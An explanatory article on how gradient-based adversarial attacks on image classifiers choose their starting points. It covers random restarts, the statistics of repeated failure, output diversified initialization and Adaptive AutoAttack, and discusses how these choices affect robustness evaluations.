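# How starting points are chosen for gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks

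## Gradient attacks and why the starting point matters

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a search for a small change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. In the most common setting, the network classifies images and the change is too slight for a person to notice. A gradient-based attack computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, moves the image in the direction that increases the error, and usually repeats this many times. Researchers run these attacks on trained networks to measure their robustness, and during training so that the network learns from the altered images.

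The obvious starting point for the search is the original image, but the search can start from any image within the permitted distance of it. The choice matters because each step depends only on the slope at the current position. If two runs of the same attack on the same image start at different points, one can produce a misclassified image while the other fails, purely because of that difference.

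A few definitions make this precise. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (a list of numbers such as pixel values) and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Write y for the correct class. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is the set of inputs x′ in which every coordinate differs from that of x by at most ε, so the "ball" is really a box. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define the margin at x′ as the smallest gap between the correct class's logit and any other:

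h(x′) = min { f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) : i ≠ y }

A counterexample is any x′ in the ball with h(x′) ≤ 0. If the ball contains none, the network is robust at x.

Attacks usually increase a loss instead of optimizing the margin directly. The standard loss is the cross-entropy L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The loss does not always determine whether the network is wrong. With two classes, the network is wrong once L exceeds about 0.69, but with ten classes it can still be right at a loss of 1.2, where the correct class has a probability of 0.3 and every other class has less.

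### One step and many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. They replaced the loss near x with its linear approximation. Under that approximation the most damaging change in the box pushes every coordinate to its limit, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

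x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The predicted gain is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it can grow with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 made a maxout network, which has piecewise linear units, misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the step reaches the highest loss in the ball wherever the attack begins. For deep networks, however, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean images and their FGSM counterparts lay in different linear regions, and that the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. So the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss at distance ε.

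The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on attack and defence:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns a point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means resetting any coordinate that has passed its limit to that limit. The formula does not specify the starting point, x₀. The code in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* has a switch that starts PGD either at the original image or at a point with every coordinate drawn at random from within ε of it. By default, the attack takes 20 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.1, just enough to cross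 the ball from one face to the other. Running the attack again from a new x₀ is called a restart.

### Why runs end in different places

The loss is not concave over the ball, even for very simple models. If it were, it would have no separate peaks, and gradient ascent with suitable steps would reach the top from any starting point. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input, so it is highest at the edges of the box, and with three or more classes several corners can be local maxima (points from which every small move within the box lowers the loss). The box around a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. In a deep network, the loss also bends wherever a hidden unit switches on or off.

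One dimension is enough to show what follows from this. Let the input be a single number, the original input 0 and the radius 1, so that the ball is the interval [−1, 1]. Let the loss be

L(x) = 0.4·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 0.3)

where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, the function that hidden units in many networks apply. Call any x with L above 0.5 a violation, the toy version of a counterexample. The graph has a gentle slope on the left that rises to 0.4 at x = −1, a flat floor between 0 and 0.3, and a steep slope on the right that passes 0.5 at x = 0.55 and reaches 1.4 at x = 1.

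| Starting point | Share of uniform random starts | Slope there | PGD ends at | Final loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | −0.4 | x = −1 | 0.4 | fails |
| 0 to 0.3 | 15% | 0 | where it began | 0 | fails |
| 0.3 to 1 | 35% | +2 | x = 1 | 1.4 | succeeds |

A run from a random start succeeds 35% of the time. Pure guessing would succeed 22.5% of the time, since that share of the interval lies beyond 0.55, and following the gradient makes starts between 0.3 and 0.55 succeed too. The original input is one of the worst places to begin because standard software sets the slope of relu at zero to zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves from it. If a run starts on the left, neither more steps nor a different step size will make it succeed, because every gradient along its path points away from the violation. Only a new starting point helps, and the number of restarts needed depends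 on the width of the range of successful starts.

The loss of real networks has many separate maxima. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the balls around individual images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The maxima that the runs reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the line between any two. But the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. If that were right, the starting point would matter little. They conceded that their runs did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

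That concession turned out to matter. If the steep right-hand slope in the toy example took up a millionth of the interval, a hundred thousand random starts would probably all miss it, and their final losses would look reassuringly alike.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found two images on which PGD from 100,000 random starts produced no counterexample. When they first moved each start using interval gradients (slopes of output limits computed over a region) and then ran the same PGD, more than 50,000 of the 100,000 runs succeeded. They had picked the images from those on which PGD failed and their own attack succeeded, so the result doesn't show how common such images are. It does show that clustered losses don't prove a search has found nearly everything.

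### Lower and upper bounds

The quantity that an attack is after is the worst-case loss, the maximum of L over the perturbation ball. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed can explode as the network grows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, describe the two ways of approximating it. An attack returns one point in the ball, and the loss at one point cannot exceed the maximum, so every attack gives a lower bound. The upper bound comes from bound propagation, which passes the whole ball through the network layer by layer and yields output limits that no point in the ball can exceed:

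loss at the attack's final point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the output limits

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the version that takes the least computation. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the value of every unit. To get the upper limit for a unit in the next layer, it multiplies the positive weights by the inputs' upper limits and the negative weights by their lower limits, then sums the products and adds the bias. The lower limit uses the opposite pairing. A relu layer replaces any negative limit with zero. The method is sound because the limits enclose every output the network can produce from inputs in the ball.

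In the toy example, for x in [−1, 1], the first term of L lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0 and 1.4, so the upper bound is 1.8. The true maximum is 1.4. The bound is too high because the method adds the maximum of each term, although the first occurs at x = −1 and the second at x = 1.

Comparing the bounds with the threshold for a violation shows whether an input is broken (an attack has found a counterexample), certified (the upper bound rules one out), or undecided. Verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no counterexample exists, have the same three outcomes. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) records them as non-robust, robust, and timeout or unknown.

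In the toy example, interval bounds certify the input at 0 for a ball of radius 0.4, where the upper bound is 0.36, below the threshold of 0.5. At radius 0.5, the bound is 0.6 but the true maximum is only 0.4, so the input is robust but interval bounds cannot prove this. The same is true for every radius from about 0.46 to 0.55. Splitting the interval at 0 and bounding each half separately gives upper bounds of 0.2 and 0.4, which certifies the input at radius 0.5. Verifiers that split problems this way use branch and bound, and the complete ones always reach an answer given enough time.

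The share of inputs left undecided varies widely between networks. The tutorial chapter has two MNIST networks, both with ε = 0.1. The first was trained on PGD attacks, and its error under PGD on test images is only 2.8%. Interval bounds certify none of those images, so about 97% are undecided. The second was trained to minimise the interval bound itself. Its error under PGD is 7.79% and its worst-case error according to the bound is 9.67%, which leaves under 2% undecided. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had already reported that the bound can be quite weak for networks in general, but that suitable training makes it tight.

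A better verifier also shrinks the undecided group, with no change to the network. In an MNIST example in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), at most 48% of inputs could be robust. A fast verifier certified 14%, and adding a slower, tighter one raised this to 36%, so the undecided share fell from 34% to 12%. (The paper calls uncertified inputs "non-robust", although they may have no counterexample.) Branch and bound can leave very few cases undecided on small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that, with 45 seconds per query, it timed out on 1% of MNIST instances and 5% of those for TaxiNet, a vision model for steering aircraft on the ground.

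A better starting point can shrink the undecided group by raising the loss the attack finds, rather than by lowering the upper bound. In the toy example, an attack that starts at −0.5 returns a loss of 0.4. The upper bound is 1.8 and the threshold lies between the two, so the input is undecided. On the same network, an attack that starts at 0.4 returns a loss of 1.4, which exceeds the threshold, so the input is broken. Anyone can check this result by running the network once on the point the attack found.

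Each such discovery in a test set raises the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a counterexample. It also lowers the measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly even under every attack tried. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so better attacks can only lower it towards the true value. The certified inputs limit how far it can fall. No choice of starting point can push the error above 9.67% on the second tutorial network, but the interval bounds set no upper limit on the error for the first.

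A failed attack cannot certify an undecided input, wherever the attack starts. In the toy example, every attack fails at radius 0.5 because no counterexample exists, but an attack from the left also fails at radius 1, where counterexamples make up more than a fifth of the interval. This also happens outside the toy example. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples planted in known places, and PGD misses them. If a verifier is sound, no attack can succeed from any starting point on an input it has certified, so finding a counterexample to a certified input reveals an error in the verifier.

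## Random starting points and repeated restarts

Adding random noise to the original image takes the least computation of any way to change an attack's starting point, because it requires no gradients. Each new draw of noise gives a new run. Random restarts are therefore the baseline for more elaborate ways of choosing a starting point. Their success rate follows a simple formula, which shows how much evidence of robustness a failed search provides.

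### Drawing the noise

Attacks with random starts usually draw the starting point uniformly from the perturbation ball, here a box that extends ε from the original image in each coordinate. With many coordinates, such a point is almost never close to the original image or to a corner of the box. Its straight-line distance from the original is about ε·√(d/3), where d is the number of coordinates, which is 58% of the distance to a corner. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.3, the starting point is about 4.9 from the original and a corner is 8.4 from it. Two independent draws are about 6.9 apart, so repeated runs also start far from each other.

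A corner start sets each coordinate to −ε or ε at random with equal probability. A linear loss would reach its maximum at a corner, but a random corner has about half its coordinates at the wrong limit, and these have to cross the whole box. A Gaussian start draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then projects the point onto the ball. About 32% of the coordinates land exactly on a limit if σ equals ε, but only about 5% do if σ is half of ε, which also keeps the start nearer to the original image.

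Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel has the value 0 and can only become brighter, so an attack that adds uniform noise and then clips the result leaves the pixel unchanged half the time. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) first compute each pixel's permitted range. They start the first run at the centre of that range and draw later starts uniformly from it. With ε = 0.3, the centre for a black pixel is 0.15, so the first run doesn't always start at the original image.

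Some attacks, such as the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), have no fixed ball to draw starting points from, because they look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) draw FAB's restarts from a sphere around the original image. Its radius is half the size of the best change found so far, so new starts move closer to the original as the attack improves. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, the radius is half a preset threshold.

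### Flat and misleading gradients

In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the loss is flat around the original input, so PGD never moves from it. A very confident network can produce nearly the same situation. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin h is −1/(1 + eʰ), which is about −0.007 at a margin of 5 and about −0.000000002 at a margin of 20. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is harmless unless rounding turns a coordinate's gradient into exactly zero, in which case that coordinate doesn't change. Starting from a random point helps if the loss is flat only near the original image, but not if it is flat throughout the ball.

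A large gradient can also point the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image. They also found that larger changes were less closely related to that gradient. An attack that relies only on the gradient at the original image would miss such adversarial examples.

How much the random start matters depends on the network. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of start on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255 and 7 steps. Robust accuracy was 43.2% when PGD started from random noise and 43.27% when it started from the original image (a "zero start"), a difference of about 7 images in a test set of 10,000. When the attack used the gradient itself instead of its sign, the zero start was slightly stronger, lowering robust accuracy to 44.49%, compared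 with 44.65% for the random start. The choice of start therefore had much less effect than the choice of update rule, which changed robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

The steps are large enough to leave little trace of the starting point, which explains much of this. On the first PGD step, the average pixel moved by about half the radius of the ball. After seven steps, 87% of the pixels were at one of their two limits, and Yang and colleagues report that the starting point did not affect this share.

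The noise alone causes few misclassifications. In a separate test with ε = 16/255, Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks at the random start, before any gradient step, and found it 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points lower than on clean images. Two steps of APGD then lowered accuracy much further. On one network, accuracy was 91.2% on clean images, 90.0% at the random start and 47.7% after the two steps.

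Networks trained with logit pairing, a family of defences from 2018, looked far more robust under ordinary PGD than they were. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the logits of two images together. The pair can be an image and its adversarial version (adversarial logit pairing) or two unrelated clean images (clean logit pairing). A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Later that year, Mosbach and colleagues attacked the networks with more steps and many random restarts. They concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing had made the attack's search harder without making the networks robust. Adversarial logit pairing did give some robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

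Croce and Hein cite that evaluation to support their view that restarts help most attacks, especially against networks trained for robustness. The result of Yang and colleagues suggests a narrower rule. Training on PGD attacks left a loss surface on which either start worked about equally well. Logit pairing distorted the surface around the image, and a single run against it was unreliable. An evaluator who meets a new defence doesn't know in advance whether it distorts the surface in this way, and restarts are an easy way to find out.

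### The experiment with 100,000 starts

The training method of Mądry and colleagues depends on PGD coming close to the worst case in the ball. They tested whether it does with 100,000 runs per image on five images, attacking both a normally trained network and one trained on PGD attacks.

The final losses were tightly clustered, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained network. The runs' final perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other, as independent random directions would be in so many dimensions. Even where the loss dipped between two end points, it stayed well above the loss at a random point in the ball.

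They called PGD the "ultimate" first-order adversary because they conjectured that no other gradient attack would do much better. A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack of this kind. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing time. They also pointed out that gradient methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning, so a defence against all first-order attacks would be worth having.

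The argument concerns the height of the loss, but an evaluation counts misclassified images. If the loss at which an image becomes misclassified falls inside the narrow cluster, some runs end just above it and others just below, so the starting point determines whether the attack succeeds. The MNIST evaluation in the same work shows signs of this. With 40 steps at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run and 90.4% after 20. With 100 steps, it was 91.8% after one run and 89.3% after 20. Even on this network, which was meant to support the argument, restarting the 40-step attack lowered accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. The two images on which Wang and colleagues succeeded only with interval gradients are more direct evidence against the argument.

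### What repeated failure shows

For one input and one attack, let p be the probability that a run from a random start finds a counterexample. This is the share of the starting distribution from which the attack succeeds, 0.35 in the one-dimensional example. If the starts are independent, k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

probability of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the example, this gives 72.5% after 3 runs and 98.7% after 10. (Papers often write "5 restarts" for five runs in total, and k here counts the first run too.)

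A test set contains inputs with different values of p, so the measured robust accuracy after k runs is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over the inputs. Suppose 60% of the inputs have p = 0, 30% have p = 0.5 and 10% have p = 0.01. The table gives the percentage of the test set in each group that is still unbroken.

| Runs | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 15.0 | 9.9 | 84.9% |
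| 10 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 69.1% |
| 100 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0% |

The first ten runs find nearly all the easy cases, and progress then slows sharply. Going from 10 runs to 20 lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 68.2%. An evaluator who saw so small a change might well conclude that the attack had converged, even though the measured accuracy still had another 8.2 points to fall.

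The success rate of one run is not enough to predict the result of ten. On this test set, the probability p that a run breaks an input averages 0.151. If p were the same for every input, ten runs would leave only 19% of inputs unbroken. They actually leave 69%, because the successes are concentrated on the same easy inputs.

Most of the computing goes to inputs that no run will break, because an attack can drop an input once it finds a counterexample but has to complete every run on the rest. In the table's last row, the inputs with p = 0 account for about 98% of all runs. Timings by Yamamura and colleagues are consistent with this. One run of APGD on a CIFAR-10 network took 6 minutes 45 seconds and broke 48.7% of the images, while five runs took about 22 minutes, or 3.3 times as long. If the later runs attacked only the remaining images, five runs would be expected to take 1 + 4 × 0.513,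 or about 3.1, times as long as one.

Now suppose that all k runs on an input fail. The failures are compatible with any p for which (1 − p)ᵏ is not too small. Setting that probability to 5% gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation is good when k is large. Ten failures put the limit on p below 26%, a hundred below 3%, and a thousand below 0.3%, but no number of failures brings it to zero. If a steep slope takes up a millionth of the starting distribution, 100,000 runs would miss it with a probability of about 90%, and an attacker would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

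The limit holds for one input at a time. If many inputs in a test set have p = 0.03, about 5% of them will survive 100 runs by luck. The value of p also depends on the attack as well as the network. An input can have p = 0 for PGD on one loss because no path reaches a counterexample, while a different loss or step size may find one. So the 60% in the worked case is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

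By the same arithmetic, for the images that Mądry and colleagues tested in the experiment with 100,000 starts, an isolated maximum with a much higher loss can attract at most about 0.003% of random starts. This is strong evidence about those images but weak evidence about images in general, because there were only five. Even if 45% of all images had an outlier that the experiment would detect, a random sample of five would include none of those images about 5% of the time.

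### More starts or more steps

An attacker with 500 gradient steps to spend on an image can make five runs of 100 steps or one run of 500. Yamamura and colleagues tried both with their auto conjugate gradient attack, ACG. APGD adds some momentum from the previous move to PGD's gradient step. ACG instead builds its direction from the current gradient and the previous direction:

sₜ = ∇L(xₜ) + βₜ · sₜ₋₁

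The coefficient βₜ depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step and may be negative. The attack then steps along the sign of sₜ, using APGD's step sizes. Its loss is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

Yamamura and colleagues attacked 64 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Five short runs broke more images on 39 networks, one long run broke more on 23, and there were two ties. The differences were under 0.2 percentage points on all but two networks and never more than 0.45. On CIFAR-10, each option did better on 20 networks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes, five runs did better on 19 of 22, so new starts may have a slight advantage there. The researchers concluded that the variety in ACG's search comes from its update direction, not from the random starts.

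They did not run the same comparison for APGD, but other results suggest it would come out differently. APGD's success rate levelled off early in a 100-step run, and its loss improved little towards the end even in a 1,000-step run. More steps would therefore help APGD little. Restarting from new points also helped little. Going from one run to five raised its success rate by between 0.07 and 0.39 points on 63 of the 64 networks, and by 0.94 points on the other. One run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the networks, even though a step takes almost the same time in both attacks.

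The reason seems to be the wrong class that each attack targets. At each step, the loss pushes the input towards the wrong class with the highest logit. On the CIFAR-10 networks, ACG changed its target class at least once on 42% of inputs, while APGD did so on only 1.4%. For 96% of the images that ACG broke and APGD did not, the two attacks ended with different target classes. A restart from random noise often leads APGD to target the same class again, which helps explain why other methods choose starting points by their effect on the network's outputs.

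### When a better start pays for itself

A start chosen with some knowledge of the network usually costs extra gradients, and the attacker could have spent those on more random runs. Let a plain run cost n gradients and succeed with probability p₀, and let an informed run cost n + s and succeed with probability p₁. A budget of B gradients buys B/n plain runs or B/(n + s) informed ones. The probabilities that every run fails are

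plain: (1 − p₀)^(B/n)
informed: (1 − p₁)^(B/(n + s))

The informed start is better when its failure probability is lower. Taking the B-th root of both sides removes the budget:

(1 − p₁)^(1/(n + s)) < (1 − p₀)^(1/n)

Solving for p₁ gives the success rate that the informed start has to exceed:

p₁ > 1 − (1 − p₀)^(1 + s/n)

If both probabilities are small, the condition is roughly p₁/p₀ > 1 + s/n. A start that adds 20% to the compute for a run has to raise the success rate by about 20%, for example from 1% to 1.2%. The required gain in percentage points is larger for inputs that are already easy to attack. For the same 20% of extra compute, a success rate of 50% has to rise to 56.5%. If the start takes as much compute as the run, 50% has to become 75%. Where p₀ is zero, any success justifies the extra compute, given a large enough budget.

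The rule assumes that the informed runs are independent, so the start must contain some randomness. A deterministic start, such as the original image, gives the same result every time, so a sensible plan is to try it once and then use random starts, as Yamamura and colleagues did.

It also applies to one input at a time, and the best start for a test set can depend on the budget. In the worked case, where a plain run takes 100 gradients, an informed start might add 20 gradients, raise the success rate on hard inputs from 0.01 to 0.1, and lower it on easy ones from 0.5 to 0.4. A comparison of single runs would favor the plain start, which gives a measured robust accuracy of 84.9% against 87.0% for the informed start. With 1,200 gradients per input, however, the informed start is the stronger attack, because ten informed runs lower robust accuracy to 63.7% and twelve plain runs lower it only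 to 68.9%.

Yang and colleagues tested a different way to begin an attack that adds almost no computation. They replaced the first two of APGD's 100 steps with steps that use the full gradient and let the stored perturbation go beyond the ball, clipping it only before the image is passed to the network. Their version started from the original image, while APGD started from random noise. After two steps, robust accuracy under the new version was lower on all 11 networks, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. After 100 steps, the difference had shrunk to at most 0.33 points, and on one network it had disappeared. When the ordinary attack has enough steps to catch up, a new start is useful only if it leads to counterexamples that the later steps would not have reached anyway.

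### Restarts in standard evaluations

AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test, relies little on random restarts. Its standard version gets most of its variety from different losses and target classes. It runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss from a random start, then runs APGD towards nine wrong classes in turn, does the same with FAB, and finishes with Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. A slower version called "plus" adds five-run versions of the untargeted gradient attacks.

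Figures from Yamamura and colleagues support this design. They list AutoAttack's published success rate for eight of the networks they attacked with five runs of APGD. AutoAttack's rate was higher on all eight, by between 0.4 and 8.9 percentage points. The largest gap was on the network where restarts had helped APGD most. Five runs raised APGD's success rate there from 48.7% to 49.7%, while AutoAttack reached 58.6%, so the four extra random starts closed only about a tenth of the gap between a single APGD run and AutoAttack. AutoAttack takes much longer, however, so the two attacks were not compared at equal running time.

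Researchers also use restarts to check comparisons between networks. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) studied differential attention, a change to the attention layers of image models. An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Differential attention computes two sets of weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other to cancel noise. In their main experiments, models with differential attention were generally easier to attack with small changes to the input than models with standard attention.

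Those experiments reported success rates averaged over several runs. Such an average estimates the mean of p, so it does not rise with more runs. For the check, Takahashi and colleagues ran PGD from three random starts per input. Success rates rose on all four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO). Differential attention was still the more vulnerable design under small changes to the input, and adding layers had the same pattern of effects as before.

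This makes it unlikely that the ranking was due to chance in the single starts. Three runs are still a weak test, since three failures on an input only put p below 63%. A ranking can also reverse with more runs if one network's counterexamples are harder to find. Suppose that PGD can break 40% of the inputs of one network, each with p = 0.5, and 60% of the inputs of another, each with p = 0.1. After three runs, the attack has broken 35% of the first network's inputs and 16% of the second's, so the second looks much more robust. After 100 runs, it has broken 40% and 60%, which reverses the ranking.

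## Starting points chosen by the network's outputs or by a different first objective

Two random starts can be far apart in the perturbation ball and still give almost the same logits, and runs from them then tend to move toward the same wrong class. Several attacks try to avoid this by first optimizing something other than the usual loss. Some increase a random combination of logits, and others begin with one loss and finish with another.

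### Why distant starts can give similar logits

Let g be the gradient of one logit at the original image. A small change δ alters that logit by about g·δ, the sum over all coordinates of the gradient times the change. If each coordinate of δ is uniform noise in [−ε, ε], the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total whose size is typically about ε‖g‖₂/√3, where ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g. An FGSM-style step of size ε along the sign of g changes the logit by about ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

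If all the entries of g are equally large, the step changes the logit √(3d) times as much as typical noise does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the ratio is 96. The ratio is smaller when a few pixels dominate the gradient, and the linear approximation is rough over a whole ball, but the ratio is still large in practice.

In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured how much the outputs of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network varied between starts. They generated ten starts for each of 100 images and computed the average distance between the logits of two starts for the same image. With uniform noise, the distance was 0.38. Two ordinary PGD steps raised it only to 0.43, probably because they moved every start in much the same direction. Their own method raised it to 6.41, about 17 times the distance for noise.

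### Output diversified initialization

That method is called output diversified initialization, or ODI. Each run begins at a random point x₀ in the ball. The attacker then draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇(w·f(xₖ))) ), where w·f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + w_C f_C(x)

Here C is the number of classes, η is the step size and Π is the projection onto the ball. The normal attack starts from the point reached after these steps, and the next run draws new weights. Tashiro and colleagues usually took two steps with η equal to ε, which is just enough to cross the ball from one face to the other. They also tried up to 16 steps and step sizes down to an eighth of ε, and the mean robust accuracy varied by 0.05 percentage points.

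An ODI step takes about as long as a PGD step, so each ODI run in the main comparison had two fewer PGD steps than a plain run. The comparison used 20 runs per image, and all the networks were adversarially trained. The second pair of columns is for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. These columns give the average Euclidean size of the smallest such change found in ten runs, so a lower number again means a stronger attack.

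| Dataset | Gradients per PGD run | Robust accuracy, plain PGD | Robust accuracy, ODI then PGD | Smallest change, plain | Smallest change, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

ODI helped least on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network is closer to linear than the others, so that pixel differences carry over more directly to its logits. They did not test this explanation.

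The improvement can be much larger on other defences. Against six published CIFAR-10 defences, going from one plain PGD run to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing the 20 plain starts with ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. The defence with the largest drop went from 56.49% to 39.52%, moving it from third place among the six to last. An evaluator who used only plain random starts would have ranked these defences wrongly, and more restarts of that kind showed little sign of correcting the order.

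ODI also needed far fewer gradient steps. With 400 steps per image, it lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in the table to 44.45%, while a carefully tuned PGD attack had reached 44.51% with 180,000. A tuned version of ODI reached 44.00% with 3,000 steps. The previous best result, 44.03%, came from the MultiTargeted attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and used 180,000 steps. The tuned version of ODI also used a larger initial step size that shrank during the run, so the better starting points may not account for the whole saving.

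Tashiro and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the number of restarts. ODI outperformed plain starts in every setting as restarts accumulated, but the first ODI run was sometimes worse than the first plain run. This is because ODI's random weights ignore the correct label, so with ten classes the correct class receives the largest weight in one draw in ten on average. A run with such weights may begin with the correct class further ahead than it was in the original image, and may then stop at a poor local maximum. Over many runs, at least one direction is usually helpful. As in the worked case of the previous section, a test with one run per image can therefore make ODI look useless on a network where 20 runs would show a clear advantage.

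### Reusing directions that worked

ODI draws its weights the same way whatever network it attacks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, 2022) tested whether some weights work better than others on a given network. They attacked 11 defended networks with 50 ODI restarts and recorded the weights from the successful runs. If all weights worked equally well, the recorded weights would average about zero.

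They did not, and the bias differed between networks. On some, successful runs tended to have a negative weight on the correct class and a positive weight on the class the network eventually predicted, as one would expect. On others, both weights tended to be positive. On still others, the correct class had a positive average weight and the eventual wrong class a negative one, so successful runs had started by moving the wrong way. Liu and colleagues suspect that these defences mask their gradients, so that the slope near the image is misleading about the rest of the ball.

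Their attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, uses this bias from the second restart onwards. The first restart is ordinary ODI on the whole test set. For each class, the attack then adds up that class's weights over all successful runs and keeps only the sign of the total. For an image that is still unbroken, it builds new weights as follows:

- If the sign for the correct class is negative, its weight is a random number between −0.5 and 0.1. If the sign is positive, the range is −0.1 to 0.5.
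- One other class, picked at random, gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its own sign.
- All remaining classes get random weights between −1 and 1, as in ODI, which keeps the starts varied.

To check that the direction itself caused any gain, Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with the adaptive direction reversed. Each version used five restarts of 30 steps. On all 11 networks, robust accuracy was lowest with adaptive directions and highest with reversed ones, with random ones in between. On a defence called Interpolation, it was 40.01% with adaptive directions, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with reversed ones. This is good evidence that the start matters on such networks, since nothing else in the attack changed.

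However, the adaptive directions improved on random ones by less than 0.2 points on seven of the networks and by more than a point on only two. Most of the benefit comes from using output directions, whether random or adaptive. In a longer test on the Feature Scatter defence, PGD from random noise left a robust accuracy of 52.98%. ODI lowered this to 38.56% and the adaptive directions to 37.92%, so adapting the directions accounted for 0.64 points of the 15-point drop. On three other defences in the same test, ODI lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points compared with noise, and the adaptive directions lowered it by at most another 0.15.

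Adaptive AutoAttack also drops the images that look hardest to break. At each restart, it ranks the images by margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and discards those with the lowest values. The discarded share rises by ten percentage points per restart to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. Without this step, most restarts would go to images that no run will break. However, a breakable image with a low loss can be discarded early and counted as robust.

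On nearly 50 networks, the complete attack always gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The saving in forward passes is larger at least partly because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses thousands of forward passes and no gradients. These figures combine the effects of the better starts and the discarding. Once ODI is in place, the discarding seems to matter at least as much as the adaptive directions. On Feature Scatter, it lowered robust accuracy by another 1.17 points, nearly twice the reduction from the adaptive directions.

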